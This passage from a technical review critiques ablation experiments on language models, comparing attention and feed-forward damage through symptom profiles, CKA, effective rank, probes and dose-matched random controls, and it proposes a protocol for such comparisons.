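This difference is real but small, about as large as the typical difference between one severity level and the next. A classifier given the profile of a single ablation was barely better than chance at distinguishing damage to attention from damage to a feed-forward block, with a balanced accuracy of 0.55 (chance is 0.5) on models it had not been trained on. The distance also fell to 2.1 points after Roll and colleagues adjusted for the length, variety and repetitiveness of the answers.

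The finding that key and feed-forward ablations differ is more reliable than the finding of which symptoms differ. When a second model, Gemma 4, rescored a sample of the answers, the distance between the two ablations was similar (9.9 points, against 9.2 with Gemini on the same answers), but different symptoms made up that distance. The cosine between the two models' difference vectors was −0.38.

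Ablations in roughly the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect on symptoms. The ablated models differed from people with aphasia in the number and mix of symptoms, although *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports a much closer match on the narrower task of naming pictures.

### The internal readings

Roll and colleagues measured hidden-state divergence in Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 1B, and also report linear CKA, rank loss and probe accuracy.

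| Measure | Key ablation | Feed-forward ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Peak hidden-state divergence, Qwen 2.5 3B | 1 (reference) | about 10 times as large |
| Peak hidden-state divergence, Gemma 3 1B | 1 (reference) | about twice as large |
| Mean linear CKA with the intact model | 0.976 | 0.933 |
| Drop in rank | 0.10 (given for "attention") | 0.40 |
| Change in linear probe accuracy | under 2% | under 2% |

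On three prompts in Qwen 2.5 3B, gate ablations also changed the next-token probabilities more than key ablations did.

Roll and colleagues conclude from the CKA scores only that feed-forward ablations shifted the representation more than attention ablations did in this test. They conclude from the probes that the ablations did not erase linearly decodable features "at the resolution of these probes", and they explicitly decline to draw conclusions about how the model computes.

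Even this reading is hard to check because the appendix on CKA, rank and probes is a single paragraph. It does not define rank or give its unit, and it does not specify the probes' labels or whether the probes were fixed or refitted. It also omits the number of texts, the severity of the ablations, and the model and tokens used.

Without a unit, a drop in rank of 0.40 could be negligible or substantial. If it is a fall in entropy measured with natural logarithms, feed-forward ablations removed 33% of the intact rank and attention ablations removed 10%. The four-to-one ratio would then compare the falls in entropy, not the directions lost.

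The probe result is also missing details. A change of under 2% could mean under two percentage points or under 2% of the original accuracy, and without knowing what labels the probes predicted, readers can't tell whether they tested anything that depends on the ablated blocks. The main text mentions syntax and semantics probes on Qwen 2.5 3B that "preserve an attention/FFN contrast". If these are the same probes, that description is hard to reconcile with changes of under 2% for both kinds of ablation.

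Gemma 3 1B has 52 blocks, so the reference CKA score for one missing block, (L − 1)/L, is 0.981. The key ablations come close to this value, while 0.933 is the score to expect from removing three or four average blocks. However, the "mean" CKA may include layers before the ablation, where the score is always 1. If so, the scores after the ablation were lower than the averages.

The fall in rank fits the idea that feed-forward blocks keep hidden states diverse, but theory does not require it, since Cirrincione argues that skip connections alone can prevent collapse. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, by contrast, feed-forward blocks lowered the effective rank in the middle of intact models. The two results need not conflict, because that paper measured rank among the tokens of one prompt right before and after a block, while an ablation also changes what all the later layers do.

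### Key ablations and the rest of attention

The divergence and CKA results for attention come from zeroing only the key matrices. At full severity, they therefore compare a feed-forward block that adds nothing with an attention block that still adds an average of its value vectors.

The ablated attention block's remaining output differs between models, which may help explain why the ratio was 10 in Qwen but only 2 in Gemma. Qwen has key biases, so a key-ablated block can still weight some positions more than others, which may keep its output closer to normal. Gemma 3 has no key biases, so its key-ablated block outputs an even average across positions. The model normalises this output before adding it to the residual stream, so it has about the usual length but a different direction. This could disturb the hidden states more than adding nothing would.

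Full ablations also limit what one can learn from comparing the seven matrices. None of the five main models has biases in these matrices, so the seven full ablations of a layer yield only three different networks. Three of the reported findings look different in this light:

- **Gate and up ablations had nearly identical CKA curves.** At full severity the curves have to be identical. The similarity is informative only if the ablations were partial, which "nearly" may hint at.
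- **Query and key ablations produced similar symptoms, and so did value and output ablations.** Roll and colleagues point out that this mirrors the roles of the matrices. At full severity, the members of each pair are the same network.
- **Of the 35 ways to split seven matrices into groups of three and four, the split into feed-forward and attention gave the largest distance.** This split keeps all the identical networks together, while most others average unlike networks and so blur the differences between them. The next-best split put the output matrix with the feed-forward ones and gave 3.3 points, against 3.7.

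### The number of zeroed weights

A feed-forward matrix is usually much larger than a key matrix. Over layers 0 to 12 of Gemma 3 1B, a full gate ablation zeroes 27 times as many weights as a full key ablation. Feed-forward ablations might do more damage simply because they zero more weights.

Roll and colleagues tested this by zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights. They used Gemma 3 1B, 20 prompts and three random draws per condition.

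| Ablation of layers 0 to 12 | Weights zeroed | Mean answer length | Share of distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.4 | 0.47 |
| All key weights | 3.8 million | 2.9 | 0.16 |
| As many random weights | 3.8 million | 27.3 | 0.48 |
| All gate weights | 103.5 million | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| As many random weights | 103.5 million | 36.3 | 0.50 |

Zeroing 3.8 million key weights reduced the answers to about three words, while zeroing 27 times as many random weights did not shorten them at all. The number of weights zeroed is clearly a poor measure of how strong an ablation is. Llama 3.2 1B also shows this, because its query matrices have four times as many weights as its key matrices, yet fully zeroing either set has the same effect.

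The symptom scores separate the two kinds of damage less well. A local scoring model found at least one symptom in 90% of answers after the gate ablation and in 97% after the random ablation of the same size. It found symptoms in 83% of answers after only 3.8 million random weights were zeroed, so it may mark a lot of normal text as faulty.

Skipping the same number of layers can have very different effects depending on which layers are skipped. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, studied Qwen3.5 0.8B, in which 6 of the 24 layers use ordinary attention and the others use a recurrent form that needs less computation. Skipping the six attention layers raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) from 7.6 to 625. This was worse than skipping six random layers in four of five draws, which raised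 it to 350 on average. The fifth draw included the first layer and raised perplexity to 204,370. That one result brought the average for all five draws to 41,154, which makes the attention layers seem unusually unimportant.

### Zero as the replacement value

When Roll and colleagues replaced masked weights with the average weight instead of zero, the results showed little about the choice of replacement value, but they showed how unstable a damaged model's output is. The researchers compared the answers by standardised text features, such as length and repetition. Switching from zero to the matrix average moved the features of an ablated model's answers by 1.37 on average, while the distance between key and feed-forward ablations was 1.16. The comparison is slightly unfair, because 1.16 seems to be a distance between averages, in which random variation partly cancels. Still, a replacement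 only 0.2% as large as the original weights changed the text substantially.

A better check would be mean ablation, which replaces a block's whole output with its average. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) used it on layers and modules in transformers that have separate layers for building up a state and for making predictions. Zero and mean ablation ranked the layers similarly, but the sizes of the effects differed. If this is true of language models in general, the finding that feed-forward ablations change hidden states more than key ablations might hold under mean ablation, but the ratios of 10 and 2 might not.

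### Matching the dose

Feed-forward ablations might produce a different mix of symptoms only because they disturb the model more, so Roll and colleagues compared ablations that disturb it about equally. They took four layers each from Gemma 3 1B and the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, and measured each ablation's dose, or how much it disturbs the model, both as the KL divergence between the intact and ablated next-token probabilities and as the relative change in the last token's hidden state at the last layer. They then paired each of the 96 feed-forward ablations with the attention ablation of the same layer that had the closest dose, and looked up both symptom profiles in the main experiment.

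| Matched on | Median difference in dose | Median distance between profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token KL | 5% | 28.3 points |
| Change in the last hidden state | 1% | 28.3 points |
| Both | 7% for KL, 5% for the hidden state | 27.2 points |

(The paper gives the differences in dose as base-10 logarithms: 0.021, 0.004, 0.028 and 0.023.)

Roll and colleagues conclude that feed-forward profiles still do not resemble attention profiles after matching on these measures. This makes a difference in dose a less likely explanation, though they do not claim to have ruled it out. The match covers only two models, the probabilities of a single next token, and one hidden state per prompt. They also acknowledge that the random masks used to measure the dose may not have been the ones used to produce the symptom scores. This could affect at least the 72 pairs in which the feed-forward ablation was partial.

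For every feed-forward ablation, some attention ablation in the same layer changed the last hidden state by a similar amount, always within a factor of 1.8. The matching attention ablations were most likely value or output ablations, since these remove the attention output altogether. Feed-forward ablations moved the hidden states further than key ablations in the separate divergence test, but that result doesn't show that they have a larger effect than attention ablations in general.

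Roll and colleagues matched only the average dose over the 20 prompts, so two paired ablations could still differ in dose on individual prompts. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* used a stricter match. It reduced hidden states to their largest components and compared this with several kinds of random disturbance, each scaled to the same size for every prompt and layer, with an error of about 0.01%. Removing the small components lowered accuracy more than any of the random disturbances in only 2 of 12 settings.

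### Is 28 points a large distance?

The 28.3-point distance and the 3.7-point distance in the main experiment measure different things. The 3.7 points separate averages over hundreds of ablations, while 28.3 points is a typical distance between two single ablations, each scored on 20 answers. A single ablation's profile contains far more random variation than an average does. Each answer counts for five points in a symptom rate, so two profiles are 28.3 points apart if eight of the symptoms differ by two answers each.

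One can estimate how far apart two profiles would be if the ablations had exactly the same underlying symptom rates. Let pₖ be the rate of symptom k and n the number of prompts. If all the answers were independent, the expected squared distance would be

(2/n) Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

At the average rates in the main experiment, the sum is close to 1. With 20 prompts, random variation would then typically produce a distance of about 31 points, slightly more than the 28.3 points between the matched pairs. This estimate is too high, because both ablated models answered the same prompts, and some prompts tend to produce the same symptom in any model. If these shared tendencies accounted for half of the variation, the distance would be about 22 points, so random variation could still account for most of the observed distance.

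The results for the two models fit this explanation. With matching on the hidden state, the median distance was 17.0 points in Gemma and 46.2 in Llama. Gemma was instruction-tuned and this Llama model was not, and instruction tuning reduced the number of symptoms by 81% in the main experiment. More symptoms allow larger random differences, although a real effect could also be larger in a model with more symptoms.

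The choice of mask also affects the results. Roll and colleagues drew three random masks at 75% severity for the key, gate, up and down matrices in two layers of Gemma, and had Gemma 4 score ten symptoms. Profiles from the same matrix with different masks were 0.135 apart on average, while key profiles were 0.173 from feed-forward profiles. If random variation and the real difference add as squares, the real difference is about √(0.173² − 0.135²), or 0.11. The two distances were almost equal (2.42 and 2.51) when measured on text features alone. Roll and colleagues say that such features separate attention from feed-forward ablations only weakly once one allows for the choice of mask.

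Roll and colleagues do not report the most useful comparison, which is the distance between two *attention* ablations at the same dose. If that distance is also about 28 points, then the distance between matched attention and feed-forward ablations is not evidence that the kind of component matters. If it is 15, much of the distance between matched ablations depends on the kind. The weak classifier in the main experiment suggests the first possibility, because large and consistent differences between the two kinds would have made single profiles easier to classify.

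This baseline needs only the kind of data they already have. It would pair each attention ablation with a different one of the same layer and a similar dose, excluding pairs that are the same network at full severity. Huang (2026) ran a comparable control for single attention heads in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* Huang selected the five most important heads on one set of examples, measured their effect on another set, and compared it with the effects of 1,000 draws of other heads, including heads from the same layers. The selected heads had a clearly larger effect than either kind of control (p = 0.001).

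Without a baseline, the smaller, averaged distance is the better evidence for a difference in kind. It was still 3.2 points after Roll and colleagues removed differences in the total number of symptoms, and all five models differed in broadly the same direction. But a test that treats each model as one observation gave p = 0.09, which is close to the lowest value it could give with five models.

### Larger models

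In Qwen 2.5 7B, ablating a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, but the contrast between gate and key weights reappeared when Roll and colleagues ablated several layers at once. Zeroing 25% of the gate weights caused repetition loops in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for the same share of key weights. Zeroing key weights had little effect until the share reached 75%. Roll and colleagues did not match doses in this model, so the contrast could reflect a difference in dose, as zeroing a quarter of the key weights may disturb the model very little.

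Qwen 2.5 3B answered 70 questions about syntax and meaning with 75% of its gate, up or key matrix zeroed in layer 7, 18 or 28. Ablating the gate matrix in layer 7 lowered accuracy by 52.5 percentage points on syntax and 30.0 on meaning. Averaged over the three layers, the drops were exactly a third as large, so gate ablations in layers 18 and 28 had no net effect. Accuracy stayed near normal after ablating either the key matrix, which is part of attention, or the up matrix, which is part of the feed-forward block, as the gate matrix is. In this test, the results therefore differed between the gate matrix and the other two, rather than between feed-forward and attention.

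Zeroing all the gate weights would have had the same effect as zeroing all the up weights, so the difference comes from the partial masks. One possible reason is that the gate matrix determines which units are active. Randomly masking it can switch on units that should be off, while masking the up matrix mainly distorts units that are already on. The difference could also come from a single unlucky mask.

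### Other ablation studies from 2026

No other study discussed here applies all four measures to attention and feed-forward ablations in language models, but several do part of this.

Borobia and colleagues compared how much each layer changes the hidden state with how much accuracy the model loses when that layer is removed. They measured the change in the intact model, as the distance between the layer's input and output states divided by the norm of the input state. This is nearly the relative L2 distance that skipping the layer would produce immediately after it. In Qwen3.5 0.8B, layers with larger changes caused larger accuracy losses when removed (r = 0.55). In Falcon-H1 0.5B, which runs attention and a recurrent component side by side, the correlation was only 0.27. A measure based on next-token KL did not correlate with accuracy loss in either model. Hidden-state divergence therefore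 accounts for at most about 30% of the variation in accuracy loss between layers, and much less in Falcon-H1.

Haggi-Mani and Rish removed one attention head at a time from their small networks and used linear CKA to measure how much closer the states came to those of a matching network without attention. Removing one head in the first layer raised CKA by 0.119, while removing any other head raised it by at most 0.027. If attention components in language models are this uneven, an average such as 0.976 could combine a few ablations that have large effects with many that have little effect.

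The way researchers disable attention also affects the model's behaviour. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for ablations that make a model's stories and instructions resemble the speech of people with a chosen type of aphasia. Switching off the outputs of selected attention heads succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, while zeroing individual weights succeeded in 25. The paper suggests that removing whole heads is less likely to reduce the text to loops and stray symbols. The symptoms that Roll and colleagues attribute to attention may therefore come partly from zeroing weights at random.

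## How do the four measures combine in one experiment?

Two ablations can score the same on one measure and very differently on the others. An example with four coordinates shows how this happens and is small enough that readers can check every number by hand.

### Four changes to the same states

Suppose the hidden states have a mean of zero and four independent coordinates with variances of 100, 4, 1 and 1. Singular and plural nouns are equally common, and the fourth coordinate is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones. The other three coordinates are unrelated to grammatical number.

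| Change | Relative L2 distance | Linear CKA | Effective rank (centred) | Refitted probe | Fixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2.45 | 100% | 100% |
| Add the same vector of length 10 to every state | 0.97 | 1 | 2.45 | 100% | 50% or 100% |
| Halve every state | 0.50 | 1 | 2.45 | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the fourth coordinate (number) | 0.10 | 0.99995 | 1.99 | 50% | 50% |
| Delete the first coordinate (the largest) | 0.97 | 0.04 | 2.83 | 100% | 100% |

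Each distance is the root-mean-square length of the change divided by the root-mean-square length of the original states. The variances add up to 106, so the original length is √106, or about 10.3. Adding the vector and deleting the largest coordinate each move the states by 10, so both distances are 10/10.3. Deleting the number coordinate moves them by 1, so the distance is 1/10.3.

CKA depends on the coordinates' squared variances, which are 10,000, 16, 1 and 1. Removing the number coordinate gives a CKA of √(10,017/10,018), and removing the largest coordinate gives √(18/10,018). The effective rank depends on the singular values, which are in the ratio 10:2:1:1. Without the largest coordinate, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the effective rank is 2.83. The fixed probe fails after the shift only if the added vector moves the number coordinate by more than 1.

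The only change that destroys the label produces the smallest distance and barely affects CKA. It lowers effective rank by 19%, but deleting the third coordinate instead would give the same distance, CKA and effective rank, and the probe would still be right every time. The three label-free measures therefore can't distinguish these two deletions, even in combination.

Something similar can happen with real data. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random numbers until they resembled recordings of monkey brain activity. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either colour or motion. The artificial data reached a CKA near 1, but a decoder identified the current task less accurately from them than from the recordings. In another dataset, the score at which a decoder recovered most of the task information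 ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the similarity measure, so a fixed cut-off for a "good" score is hard to justify.

### What the joint patterns suggest

| L2 distance | Linear CKA | Effective rank | Refitted probe | Likely explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Near 1 | Steady | Steady | All states shifted, rescaled or rotated together | Centre and rescale both sets, then measure the distance again |
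| Small | Near 1 | Slightly lower | Near chance | A small component that held the label is gone | Probe for other properties |
| Large | Near 0 | Higher | Steady | One dominant component is gone | Repeat without the first token and the largest coordinates |
| Large | Near 0 | Steady | Steady | The dominant component remains, but its values no longer match the tokens | Correlate each token's position along it before and after |
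| Large | Low | Lower | Lower | The ablation removed many kinds of information | Compare with random displacements of equal length |

These explanations are likely but not proven. In the four-coordinate example, shuffling the largest coordinate's values among the tokens produces the pattern with a CKA near 0 (here 0.002) and an unchanged rank. The distance is 1.37, and the probe's accuracy stays the same.

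The average squared displacement is the squared length of the average displacement plus the variance around it, which makes a shift easy to separate from other changes. If the first term is nearly all of the total, the ablation has mostly moved every state by the same vector.

Such shifts may matter more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation of the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical pattern. The accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more in five models, including Llama and Mistral, but only at 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activations often differ from zero. However, the paper describes its replacement value as an average over all units in all layers. Positive and negative values may have cancelled out, so the high correlations in the other models do not show that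 each unit's own average was near zero.

In Roll and colleagues' feed-forward ablations, the distance was comparatively large, CKA was 0.933 and probe results barely changed. A shift could explain much of this, but if they centred the states, it could not explain the fall of 0.40 in rank. In the four-coordinate example, adding the vector and also deleting the third coordinate gives similar results: a distance of 0.98, a CKA of 0.99995, a fall of 0.46 in rank and a perfect probe score. The example shows only that this kind of explanation is possible. Roll and colleagues also reported the peak distance but the mean CKA, so the two numbers may describe different layers.

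### A protocol for comparing attention and feed-forward ablations

1. Set the whole output of the attention block or the feed-forward block to zero just before it enters the residual stream, as Keng and Sun did with their multipliers. Zeroing only the keys would leave an attention block that still adds an average.
2. Compare ablations that move the hidden states about equally far. Otherwise, a larger effect may only reflect a larger dose.
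3. For each ablation, test random displacements of the same length at the same point in the network. These show how much harm any disturbance of that size would do there.
4. Compute CKA on many more tokens than the states have coordinates, or use the debiased version. A small sample can make even unrelated states look alike.
5. State the definition of effective rank, its unit, and whether the states were centred. In the example, deleting the number coordinate lowers the effective rank by 19% if one computes it from singular values and by 5% if one uses variances, while the participation ratio falls by 2%.
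6. Report both a fixed and a refitted probe, with a confidence interval for each drop in accuracy. The two probes help separate a moved label from a lost one, and the interval shows how large a loss the test could have missed.
7. Measure the model's predictions on the same texts. The hidden states alone do not show which changes the later layers respond to.

### Checking the ablation and its dose

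Code that seems to ablate one component may do something else. Huang found that an existing program meant to disable single attention heads in GPT-2 small instead zeroed a slice of the block's final output, after the output matrix had mixed all the heads. The measured effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Zeroing a whole block's output avoids this error, but it is still worth testing that the code changes only the intended vector and that the original output returns exactly when the code is switched off.

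The size of the change in the weights is a poor guide for matching the dose. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The noise was as large, relative to the weights, as the difference between this model and the language part of its vision-language counterpart. The noise lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 72.1 to 10.7. The vision-language model scored only 9.6 points below the original.

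Matching ablations by how far they move the hidden states is better, but the comparison depends on how they are matched. If the feed-forward output has twice the norm of the attention output, halving it moves the hidden state as far, right after the block, as removing attention completely. But the halved output still carries all its information, so a refitted probe might lose no accuracy. Comparing complete removals is fairer, even if this means pairing blocks from different layers.

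Pairing blocks across layers creates another problem, because the same size of displacement does more harm at some places in a network than at others. In the image classifier MambaVision-T, Kousar and Zia compared two blocks whose removal caused displacements of about 0.19 relative to the stream. Accuracy fell by 0.58 percentage points for one and 0.08 for the other. Scrambled displacements of the same length lowered it by 0.62 and 0.11 points, so the difference came almost entirely from the blocks' positions in the network. Each block therefore needs its own random control, and the comparison between attention and feed-forward blocks should use the harm beyond what that control causes.

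### Building the random controls

Kousar and Zia's main control scrambles the displacement by shuffling its coordinates in the same order for every token. In the four-coordinate example, deleting the number coordinate lowers a refitted probe's accuracy to 50%. Moving the same displacement to the largest coordinate leaves accuracy at 100%, so the loss depends on what the ablation removed and not just on the size of the displacement.

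Shuffling can also do more harm than the real ablation. Deleting the largest coordinate leaves the fixed number probe at 100% accuracy. If the shuffle moves this large displacement to the number coordinate, the probe's accuracy falls to 54%, assuming the largest coordinate is normally distributed. Kousar and Zia saw something similar in the first layer of the vision transformer DeiT-Small, where the real ablation lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and the shuffled ones lowered it by 10.1 on average. The risk is probably greater in language models with very large coordinates.

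Their other control reverses the sign of randomly chosen coordinates of the displacement. This keeps large values in the same coordinates, but about half the coordinates still receive exactly the real displacement, so it is a weaker control. Using both controls gives some protection against the faults of each.

The control needs more than one random draw. For the first block of Swin-T, another vision transformer, the real ablation appeared to do 1.65 points more harm than the control when only one shuffle was used, but the difference fell to 0.32 points with ten shuffles.

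Small differences between real and shuffled ablations also need to be compared with the total damage. Removing one block lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.34 points in MambaVision-T, which left little room for a difference, and by 1.66 points in Swin-T. Kousar and Zia therefore divided the typical difference by the typical damage. The ratios for these two models were almost equal, at 0.20 and 0.24, while the ratio for DeiT-Small was 0.91.

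Ablating several blocks together can change the conclusion. Removing one attention block from MambaVision-T caused a loss of 1.13 points, more than removing any other single block but less than the 1.29 points lost with its shuffled controls. Removing all six attention blocks caused a loss of 20.6 points, compared with 4.2 for controls that gave each block its own shuffled order and 7.8 for controls in which blocks at the same stage of the network shared one. A shared order is the stricter control because it preserves how displacements from different blocks add up.

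### Choosing tokens and layers

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used 25,000 inputs, a suitable sample size for states with 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates. Its debiased CKA score for shuffled rows never exceeded 0.0006.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use such shuffled scores to correct the measured ones. They repeat the shuffling many times and set a threshold that unrelated states would rarely exceed. Scores below the threshold become 0, and the rest are rescaled so that a perfect score is still 1. A score of 0 then means the states are no more similar than unrelated states might be. But ablated states are usually clearly related to the intact ones, so the CKA scores of the equal-length random displacements are a more useful reference for judging whether 0.93 is low.

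Gröger and colleagues also show that picking the highest score from many layers inflates the result, even when there is no real similarity. The same applies to the peak hidden-state divergence, since a network with more layers has more chances to produce an extreme value. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer in advance, or by taking the peak over the same layers for the random controls. When several layers come within half a percentage point of the best probe accuracy, Jiang uses the earliest. Without such a rule, the choice of layer can change with the random seed.

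### Measuring predictions

Accuracy alone can miss changes in a model's predictions. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its score. On a copying task, it was right 99.5% of the time, and an ablation could make it much less confident without changing an answer. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

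Log-probability can also mislead. Roll and colleagues measured the log-probability that Gemma 3 1B assigned to transcripts from people without aphasia. Zeroing the gate matrix in layer 10 raised the average per token from −11.3 to −8.5, although the same kind of damage made the model's own answers worse. They suggest that the ablated model concentrated its probability on common words. The transcripts were also a poor test because the intact model's score was already close to −12.5, the score from assigning equal probability to each of Gemma's roughly 262,000 tokens. Texts that the intact model predicts well would leave more room for damage to lower the score.

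Kousar and Zia add the rank of the correct answer among all possible answers. Rescaling a model's logits changes its confidence but not this rank. If log-probability changes but accuracy and rank do not, the ablation has probably changed the model's confidence more than its ordering of the answers.
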